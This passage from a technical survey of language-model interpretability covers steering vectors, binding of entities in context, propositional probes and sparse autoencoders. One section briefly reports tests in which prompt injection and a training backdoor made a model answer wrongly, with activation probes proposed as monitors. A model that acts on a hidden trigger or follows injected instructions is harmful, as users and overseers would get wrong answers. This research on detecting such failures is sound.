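| Llama 3 8B | negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The vector added 12 to 26 percentage points but also multiplied disfluency by 1.5 to 2.7. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a continuation that contradicts the review is surprising even when it is well written.

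In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered individual attention heads in the first LLaMA 7B model toward truthfulness. They trained a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then added ασθ to the output of each of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, where θ is that head's direction from false to true and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ.

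A model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Li and colleagues compared several choices of θ, each at its own best strength:

| Direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

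The score rose with α up to a point, then fell as the model declined to answer more of the questions. Steering doubled the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In a comparison on the original LLaMA with little training data, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering (49.5% against 43.5%), and combining the two reached 51.4%.

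The directions also slightly raised scores on other tests, by 1.5 points on trivia questions and 4.5 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. TruthfulQA mostly measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, so these results don't show that the directions track truth in general.

### Adding and removing "not"

The strongest recent results are for negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families as they translated short sentences. The researchers computed a negation direction from 150 pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", then added or subtracted it at every token of the source sentence. They counted a trial as a success only if the translation changed polarity, kept the rest of the content, stayed in the right language and did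 not degenerate into repetition.

In English sentences, adding the direction introduced a negation in 87 to 99% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 77 to 95%. Across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, the ranges were 60 to 99% for adding and 74.5 to 100% for subtracting. Random directions typically scored 0%. A direction computed from English also worked on the other three languages, so it can't just encode the English word "not". When models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling", subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 cases.

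The added vector was two to six times as long as the average natural difference between negated and affirmative sentences, so the activations may have been outside their usual range. The sentences had only one clause, so the experiment didn't test scope. For longer sentences, Nguyen and colleagues marked the tokens of the main clause by hand and steered only those tokens, so their choice of tokens, rather than the vector, determined what the negation applied to.

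*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* examined questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases. The mechanistic experiments used only cases where the model had switched to a suitable alternative, such as Paris. In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifted the activation at the last prompt token in much the same direction for every question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean shift at layer 22. Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

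This vector is the same for questions with quite different answers, so it doesn't contain "Paris". When it is added, later layers retrieve the original answer less strongly and promote another of the same kind. The same change to the activations can therefore affect each output differently, which also matters for roles.

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) also steered two other grammatical properties, tense and aspect. Some of its experiments subtracted the direction for a sentence's current tense while adding the direction for the target tense.

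### When steering goes the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average but fail on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 datasets about traits such as sycophancy, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the trait. They measured how much the model preferred that answer at vector strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line for each question. The vector works as intended on a question if the slope is positive and has the opposite effect if it is negative.

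The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. One cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, but some vectors still worked much better when that answer had one particular letter, and the preferred letter differed between datasets. Much of the variation in slopes had no known cause. The datasets ranked similarly by average steerability in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), so average steerability depends heavily on the dataset. Vectors also tended to transfer less well to a new prompt when that prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour.

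Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples, and none was clearly best. Steering was more effective when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions across the training pairs.

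The averaging explains why. If every pair's difference has length 1 and the average cosine between two differences is c, then for a large training set the mean's length and its average cosine with an individual difference are both √c. Both are 0.9 when c = 0.81, but only 0.2 when c = 0.04. A mean can also hide two opposing groups. If the difference is +u for 60% of inputs and −u for the other 40%, the mean is 0.2u, which points the wrong way for 40% of inputs.

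Braun (2026) concludes in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The negation results fit this account, because Nguyen and colleagues' pairs differed in one well-defined way and their vectors worked on most sentences.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model and tested the same methods on detecting concepts. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The models were Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31.

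The detection task tested how well a method ranked texts that contained the concept above texts that didn't. To make the task harder, some of the negative texts used a related word in a different sense. The measure was AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method tried to work the concept into the response. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall, and one that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half the instructions and evaluated it on the other half. These are averages over the two models and four layers:

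| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
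| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT (main direction of differences between random pairs) | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, difference of means and the linear probe did not differ significantly in detection. But word counts alone scored 0.914, so vocabulary was enough to detect most of these concepts.

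Prompting steered the models best, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's scores did not improve. Difference of means worked better at the earlier of the two layers in both models. For every steering method, a stronger intervention made the model follow instructions less well.

The low SAE scores are partly due to inaccurate feature descriptions. The automatic process that generated them often misses abstract concepts, so the feature described as the Golden Gate Bridge may respond to something narrower. But using labelled training examples to choose features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering.

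### Why detection and steering need different directions

In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered less well than an SAE that was far worse at detection. Li and colleagues' probe directions also steered less well than the difference of means.

The earlier sentiment example shows how this can happen. There, an activation has entries (s + n, n), and the probe direction (1, −1) cancels the unrelated number n to leave the sentiment s. Suppose later layers recover s by subtracting the second entry from the first, and use the second entry for something else. Adding (1, −1) then raises s by 2 but also lowers n by 1, which disturbs whatever depends on n. Adding (1, 0) changes only the sentiment, even though (1, 0) is a poor detector of it.

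A probe can also use information that later layers do not use. Adding a small multiple α of a direction v to an activation changes an output score by approximately α g · v, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. A probe is trained to separate labelled texts, without reference to g, so even an accurate probe can have a direction v for which g · v = 0. Adding that direction has no first-order effect on the score.

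Conversely, any direction with a large g · v will change the output, whether or not the model uses it to represent its input. Turner and colleagues take successful steering as evidence that models use linear features. Steering is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it shows only that later layers respond to the added vector, not that the model relies on the same direction without intervention. Tan and colleagues add that any continuous function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so success on inputs similar to the training examples is weak evidence that the direction has the same meaning everywhere.

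### Exchanging agent and patient

However the model encodes the two sentences, no fixed vector can exactly turn the activation for "the tiger punched the panther" into the one for "the panther punched the tiger" and also do the reverse. If a vector v did both, adding it twice would restore the original activation, so 2v = 0 and v would be zero, which is impossible if the two activations differ.

A tensor product representation (TPR) shows what change each sentence needs. If x is the agent and y is the patient, then

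required change = (y ⊗ agent + x ⊗ patient) − (x ⊗ agent + y ⊗ patient) = (y − x) ⊗ (agent − patient)

The second factor is the same for every sentence, but the first depends on which two fillers change places. In the earlier example with four numbers, "the cat chases the dog" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the dog chases the cat" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Changing the first sentence into the second means adding (−1, 1, 1, −1). Adding the same vector to "the dog chases the cat" gives (−1, 2, 2, −1), which makes the dog even more strongly the agent.

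Averaging over more examples doesn't produce a vector that swaps agent and patient. If every noun is equally common in both roles, the required changes cancel and the difference of means is zero. If "lawyer" is usually the patient in the original sentences and the agent in the reversed ones, the difference of means will contain a direction for "lawyer as agent". Adding that vector would make the lawyer look like the agent in every sentence instead of swapping the two nouns' roles.

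Exchanging the roles in a TPR is still a linear operation, because a single fixed matrix can do it for every sentence, although adding a fixed vector can't. In the four-number code, this matrix swaps the first entry with the second and the third with the fourth.

A fixed vector can swap two nouns' roles if researchers choose where to add and subtract it. Suppose the activations at the two nouns are cat + agent and dog + patient, as in the earlier additive code, and let r = agent − patient. Subtracting r at the cat's token gives cat + patient, and adding r at the dog's token gives dog + agent. The same r works for any two nouns, but researchers must already know which noun is the agent, just as Nguyen and colleagues had to mark the clause they wanted to negate. In a left-to-right model, they would also need to intervene at later mentions of the nouns, before attention copies the roles elsewhere.

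At layers where the model has not yet combined word order with voice, adding a "passive" direction to an active sentence might lead later layers to treat the first noun as the patient, whatever the noun is. The negation vector similarly triggers a different answer to each question. For passive sentences, the researcher would have to subtract the direction instead, and success would show control over voice, not a direct edit of the roles.

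No one seems to have published an attempt to swap agent and patient with a fixed steering vector. The polar probe's steering test only raised or lowered the probability of an answer that was already correct, and McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS successfully using changes calculated for the particular words and roles. Denning and colleagues' reversible sentences would suit a direct test. Researchers could compute r from some nouns, apply it to others, and ask the model both who performed the action and who underwent it. A vector that swapped the roles would swap the two answers, while a vector that only promoted one noun would make that noun the answer to both questions.

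## Swapping activations to find which attribute belongs to which entity

Swapping an agent and a patient with a fixed vector is untested, but the same approach works for a simpler kind of binding, between people and where they live. After the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", a capable language model completes "Alice lives in the city of" with "Paris". Both cities appear in the text, and neither is more likely for someone called Alice, so the activations must record which city goes with which person.

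### What a swap can show

Activation patching can show where this record is and what form it takes. A researcher runs the model on the original text and on a second one, "Carol lives in Rome. Dan lives in Oslo." The researcher then replaces the activations at "Paris", at every layer, with those at "Rome", and leaves the first text's other activations unchanged. If the model now answers that Alice lives in Rome, it must find her city by something that Rome and Paris have in common, such as being the first city mentioned or being at the same position in the text. It can't be matching on her name, because the second text doesn't mention her.

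In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) ran this experiment on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Their texts gave the country instead of the city ("Alice lives in the capital city of France"), so the model also had to recall the capital. Replacing the activations at the first country changed the model's answer about where the first person lived, but not its answer about the second person. Replacing the activations at a name made the model assign the original person's country to the new person.

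Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the link depends on position. LLaMA applies a token's position when computing attention scores instead of storing it in the residual stream, so researchers can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. They gradually swapped the positions of the two names, and did the same with the two countries. The model's answers hardly changed. Moving a country later in the text made the model slightly more likely to choose it whichever person the question was about, which they treat as a general bias separate from the binding. Whatever connects Alice with France is therefore carried by the activations themselves.

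### Adding and subtracting binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, the binding ID, and adds a vector for it to both members of the pair:

Alice's token = Alice + n₁, Paris's token = Paris + c₁

Bob's token = Bob + n₂, London's token = London + c₂

The name and the city share a label, but n₁ and c₁ can be different vectors as long as the model can match them.

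If the vectors add, we should be able to swap the labels without copying activations from another text. Subtracting the average activation at the first place from the average at the second, over many texts, leaves c₂ − c₁, because the particular places cancel out. Adding this difference at "Paris" and subtracting it at "London" should make the model output that Alice lives in London. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 samples and measured how often the model chose the place given in the original text, after correcting for its general bias toward some answers. Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the other person's place would score 0%.

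| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – | – |
| Between the places | 0% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging both pairs of labels restores the original answers, as expected, because Alice and Paris then both have the second label. This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels, since the intervention changes the answer in one specific way, while random vectors of the same length don't change it. The researchers did have to know which tokens to change, as they would for roles.

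The model can also use labels it did not produce. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, Feng and Steinhardt first erased the difference between the two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new label vectors made by mixing known ones in various proportions. Accuracy recovered when the two new labels were far enough apart but stayed near 50% when they were close together. They suggest that attention heads compare the labels, since attention scores can measure this kind of similarity.

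Swapping labels also affected answers that required a further step of reasoning. The researchers gave the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA a text stating which countries Elizabeth and Ryan live in, then which colour the person in each of several cities likes, and tested whether it could name Elizabeth's colour. Accuracy was 73 to 79%. It fell to between 24 and 28% when the researchers exchanged the labels of either the names or the countries, and returned to 71 to 77% when they exchanged both.

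### Where binding vectors transfer and where they fail

The same vectors work across quite different texts. In a test with three people and three countries, where guessing scores 33%, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and replaced them with labels from another task:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" | 87% |
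| Foods that people like | 80% |
| Colours of shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

A label that works for both "lives in" and "likes eating" can't carry much information about which relation holds. It connects Alice with Paris, but the model has to get the meaning of "lives in" from elsewhere.

Interventions worked on most tasks in the Pythia and LLaMA models and were more reliable in larger models. They also worked for statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts": accuracy was at most 3% after a swap and at least 99% after a double swap. But in each of these tests, one term was the same in both statements, so the model only had to distinguish two pairs.

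The labelling account fails for one type of multiple-choice question. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the activations at only the end of each option word and the space after it with those from a prompt where the two letters were exchanged. These tokens are identical and in the same order in both prompts, so under the labelling account the answer should not change, but the model almost always switched letters. It had apparently stored the letter itself at the end of the option, which they call direct binding.

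### From linear probes to whole facts

Binding vectors also let researchers read facts from a model's activations without prompting it with questions. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used propositional probes to turn a text into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). They tested the probes on Tulu 2 13B, using texts that each contained six facts: the country, occupation and favourite food of two named people.

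The first step uses ordinary linear probes, one for each of the four categories. The country probe, for example, has a direction for every country on its list, computed as the mean activation for that country minus the average over all the countries. At each token, it takes the inner product of the layer-20 activation with every direction and chooses the country with the largest inner product, or none if they are all below a threshold. Together, the probes produce a list of names and a list of attributes, but don't show which attribute belongs to which name.

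The second step compares each attribute with each name, using activations from layer 15. For two tokens s and t,

score(s, t) = z_s · M z_t

where M is the same matrix for every pair. Each attribute goes to the name with the highest score.

This score is bilinear, so the pairing step is not a linear probe on either token. Checking whether a name and a city share a label is like checking whether two sentences have the same agent, in that no weighted sum of the two activations gets all four pairings right. A linear probe on "Paris" alone could still show that Paris belongs to the first pair, but not whether Alice does too, unless the model had also copied her name to that token.

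Feng and colleagues could have trained M on labelled pairs, but it would then capture only the variation in their simple training texts. They calculated it from the model's behaviour instead. They moved both names' labels to the midpoint between them, did the same for the attributes, and asked the model who lives where. With no labels to go by, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.5. They then considered small changes: adding x to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and adding y to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second. Changing only the names doesn't help, because the attributes still have identical labels. The probability rises only if x and y match, so for small changes it is roughly

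F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + x · H y

The matrix H is the mixed second derivative of F, and M is built from the strongest directions of H. Exchanging activations along these directions also swapped attributes in texts with three people, although H was computed from texts with two.

The researchers trained the probes on fixed templates and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored each probe with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements that appear in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number of distinct statements across the two lists. If a probe got four of six facts right but swapped the two foods, it would score 4/8 = 0.5. The probes' scores were within 10% of those from asking the model directly.

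Three further tests made the model's answers contradict the text. One used prompt injection, where part of the prompt tries to divert the model from its task. Another used a backdoor, where training has made the model answer wrongly when a trigger appears, and the third used gender stereotypes about occupations. In all three, the probes' statements matched the text more closely than the model's own answers did. A model can encode the right pairing and still answer wrongly, which makes the method attractive for monitoring. The result would be less impressive if a misleading instruction came after the description, because in a left-to-right model it couldn't affect activations at the earlier names and countries, and probes that read those activations would be bound to be unaffected.

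The probes recover less of a sentence's meaning than LivesIn(Alice, Laos) suggests. They assign the relation based on the type of attribute, so they label any country paired with Alice as the country where she lives, even if, in the text, she left it or has never been there. The score is also symmetric, so it could connect Alice with Bob in "Alice follows Bob" but not show who is following whom. The polar probe's directions are better suited to that.

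### Order of mention

In Feng and Steinhardt's texts, the first label always belongs to the first person and the first place. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for this order directly in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven items in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what one box contained. Using principal component analysis on the activations at the box's letter, they found a direction along which the boxes lined up in the order the text mentioned them. It was clearest in middle layers such as layer 8.

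They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the items were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The answer was coffee before any steps, and after one to six steps it was stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The steps skipped the coat, so the direction controls the answer, but not precisely enough to select every item. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay inside one range or jump over another. On average over 1,000 texts, three steps did most to promote the item three places along. They found the same kind of direction in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models, and for five other relations, such as who sells what.

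This and Feng and Steinhardt's result that position doesn't matter can both be true, because the two experiments changed different things. As the model reads the text, it can compute that Paris is the first city mentioned and encode "first" in the activation. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activation after "first" was already part of it, whereas Dai and colleagues changed the "first" itself. Dai and colleagues also used texts with filler words and repeated statements to separate order of mention from the number of tokens before a word.

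### Position, name and pointer in longer lists

A record of order works less well when there is more to keep in order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and the drinks they love. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten of their tasks. Their design makes three possible mechanisms give different answers. With four people and four cities, it looks like this:

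| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Paris | Bob, Paris |
| 2 | Bob, London | Alice, Rome |
| 3 | Carol, Rome | Carol, London |
| 4 | Dan, Oslo | Dan, Oslo |
| Question | Where does Dan live? | Where does Alice live? |

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If that activation encodes "the second group", the model should now output "London". If it encodes "Alice's city", the output should be "Paris", her city in the first text. If it already points to the word "Rome", the output should be "Rome". An output of "Oslo" would mean that the copied activation had no effect.

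Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and found all three. When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end but explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers in the middle, where many of the wrong answers came from neighbouring groups. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, and the balance between them depended on which item the question asked for. When the question asked for the last item in a group, as in "Where does Alice live?", the model mostly used the lexical mechanism.

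Answering "Who lives in Paris?" requires the pointer, because "Alice" comes before "Paris" and the activation at "Alice" can't contain information about a city the model hasn't read yet. The token "Paris" instead carries a pointer back to Alice, and when "Paris" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the earlier mention. When the researchers blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier mention and the token just after it, accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that rely on the lexical signal, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to all the listed entities at every layer.

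A pointer to "Rome" is also different from the answer "Rome". Another test used a second prompt whose answer didn't appear in the first. Copying the activation from the second prompt into the first did not make the model produce that answer, because the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying the activation from one layer later did, because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula. If the copied activation points to group p by position, l by name and r by pointer, the score of group i is

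score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + a_l [i = l] + b_r [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the equality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights and widths come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The table compares the formula's predictions with Gemma 2 2B's actual probabilities for sentences like "John performed rock music on the piano", with 20 musicians. The similarity measure is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely different ones.

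| Signals in the formula | Asked for the person | Asked for the genre | Asked for the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Using only the exact position, without blurring or the other signals, predicts worse than assuming that every group is equally likely. The 0.95 measures how similar the probabilities are, not the share of answers the formula predicts. It also comes from runs in which the researchers made the signals point to different groups. In ordinary text the signals all point to the same group, and when the researchers aligned position with one of the other two, the model consistently chose that group.

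The blurring affects what a linear probe can read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained logistic regression to identify a group's place in the list from its activations. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but the middle ones overlapped, increasingly so as the list got longer. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups removed almost all positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and also weakened the lexical signal. The paper suggests this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

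The lexical mechanism requires the token "Paris" to carry information about Alice, in addition to the city and an abstract label. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps could easily have missed this information. They moved a country into a text about different people, where any trace of its original owner's name had nothing to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model relies on position in such cases. Feng and Steinhardt also used only two or three pairs, and position is reliable for lists that short. Their binding vectors therefore describe short lists well but don't capture everything the model stores.

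### A grid of entities and relations

One label per person is not enough if the text gives two facts of the same kind about each. Suppose that Alice was born in Rome and lives in Paris, while Bob was born in Oslo and lives in London. Rome and Paris both belong to Alice, so her label can't distinguish her birthplace from her home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation:

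| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Alice | Rome | Paris |
| Entity 2: Bob | Oslo | London |

On this account, the activation at "London" encodes (2, 2). The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B on texts of several sentences, with three entities and four relations, in five domains such as cities and jobs. A linear regression from the layer 15 activations at the attributes predicted both numbers almost perfectly using two to five directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid. Both numbers are therefore linearly readable at a single token, without a bilinear step.

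Moving an attribute's activation around this plane tested whether the models use the grid. The model's score for the attribute was highest when the activation was in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly outside that cell. Perturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while perturbing them along random directions had little effect.

Dai and colleagues also changed one number at a time, using questions of the form "given like Alice to Rome, Bob to?". The right answer is Oslo, because Rome is Alice's birthplace and Oslo is Bob's. Shifting the relation number at "Rome" in the question from 1 to 2 should turn this into a question about where Bob lives. As predicted, the shift lowered the original answer's score and raised the new one's in all five domains. They chose this unusual format because a direct question, such as where Bob is now living, would let the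 model match the wording of the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the grid contributes to ordinary questions, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved.

The grid also generalizes only partly across domains. Dai and colleagues, in a shorter version of the paper published without peer review, report that a map fitted to one domain typically explained 45 to 80% of the variation in the numbers in another. The longer version improves these scores by shifting one domain's activations towards the other's. However, its formula computes a separate shift for each cell, so applying the shift requires the numbers that the map is supposed to predict. The shift lines up the cell averages of any two domains whatever their geometry, so the improvement is weak evidence of shared structure.

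Three entities are too few to show whether the grid persists in long lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that the entity number, at least, would become hard to read in the middle of a list of 20. The texts are also artificial, and when the researchers tested a set of real documents, they could identify the signal only in passages that resembled their training examples.

### Meaning or order

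Order of mention explains nearly all the evidence for the entity label. In most of these experiments, a label that meant "these two belong together" would give the same results as one that meant "these two came first", because the first person nearly always goes with the first place. Even the "respectively" sentences follow this order.

The same problem affects a comparison with propositional probes. Dai and colleagues tested their 2026 method on texts that pair occupations with genders. It identified the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't, better than the average reported for propositional probes. In their example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the text then says that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A method could get this right by matching the first person with the first gender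 and the second person with the second gender, without using where either person lives.

A better test would use text that reverses the order, such as "The cities are in reverse order. Alice and Bob live in Paris and London." The sentence about the order has to come first, since otherwise it couldn't affect the activations at the names and cities. Among the texts for which the model answers correctly, one could check whether the bilinear score pairs Alice with London or with Paris. If it paired her with Paris, the label would record order, and the model would have to correct for the reversal later. A monitor built on the label would then report the wrong city for Alice even when the model answered correctly.

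Two other tests by Dai and colleagues also suggest that the relation number reflects meaning. In the first, they wrote texts in which the first two relations concerned a person's current jobs and the last two concerned jobs the person disliked. Jobs with similar relations ended up close together in the grid's subspace, whereas a pure count would have spaced all four evenly. In the second, they reordered the facts about the second and third people but still numbered the relations by their order for the first person. Maps fitted to the original texts still worked on the shuffled ones, and vice versa, explaining about 80% of the variation, so the number doesn't simply follow word order.

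They interpret it as the order in which the text introduces the relations. But in their examples from the city domain, birthplace always comes before residence. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, the regression could be distinguishing birthplace from residence rather than first from second. That would also help explain why a map from one domain works only moderately well in another, where the first relation means something else.

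## Sparse autoencoders and relational features

Dai and colleagues had to number the entities and relations before they could use regression to find the grid. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from unlabelled activations, so it could in principle find a code for roles that no researcher had thought to test for. But SAEs often do worse than linear probes even on single properties, and there are reasons to expect more trouble with roles.

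### How an SAE learns its dictionary

In the standard form, which Yang, Guo and colleagues set out in *AlignSAE* (2025), an encoder turns an activation h into a longer vector z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each entry of z a latent. Every latent has its own direction, which is a column of W_d, so ĥ is a sum of directions multiplied by their latents' values. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

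|h − ĥ|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The second part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers usually keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

This objective favours common features. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 when it is present and is orthogonal to all the others. If a latent represents the feature with value z, the loss on those tokens is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Leaving the feature out gives a loss of 1, so the latent reduces the loss by (1 − λ/2)² each time the feature occurs. If the feature occurs in a fraction p of tokens, the average reduction is p(1 − λ/2)². An SAE with too few latents for every feature therefore minimises its loss by representing the common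 ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general version. If activations are sparse sums of fixed features, then under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of the features, starting with the most prevalent.

The objective also favours features that occur alone. If features a and b always occur together, at right angles and with strength 1, representing them with two latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (a + b)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ and leaves the other latent free to represent something else. Peng and colleagues point out that no method could separate two features that always occur together in the data.

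### Labels, splitting and absorption

To label a latent, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. The labels can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the groups of latents that responded to prompts about Spain, no label mentioned Spain.

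Absorption is a more basic fault, and it follows from the same arithmetic as the merging of a and b. Suppose a model represents a dog as animal + dog, with the two directions at right angles. Separate latents for "animal" and "dog" incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the dog latent points along (animal + dog)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the whole activation with a penalty of 1.41λ while the animal latent stays off. The animal latent then seems to represent animals in general but does not activate for dogs, which a linear probe for "animal" would detect.

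Splitting replaces a broad latent in a small SAE with several narrow ones in a larger SAE, so the features researchers find depend on the size they chose. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) draws the pessimistic conclusion in its title, but Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, and about 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. On three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, some broad features disappeared as the SAE grew and then came back at larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59% of latents matched. These results are good evidence that SAEs find some stable structure, but a stable latent is not necessarily one the model uses, and the study did not cover ordinary chat models.

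### SAEs and probes on single properties

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help classify texts. They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence implies another. They passed the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B through published SAEs with roughly 16,000 to 1 million latents. Then they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on those. They compared this with logistic regression and four other methods, some of them non-linear, applied directly to the activation.

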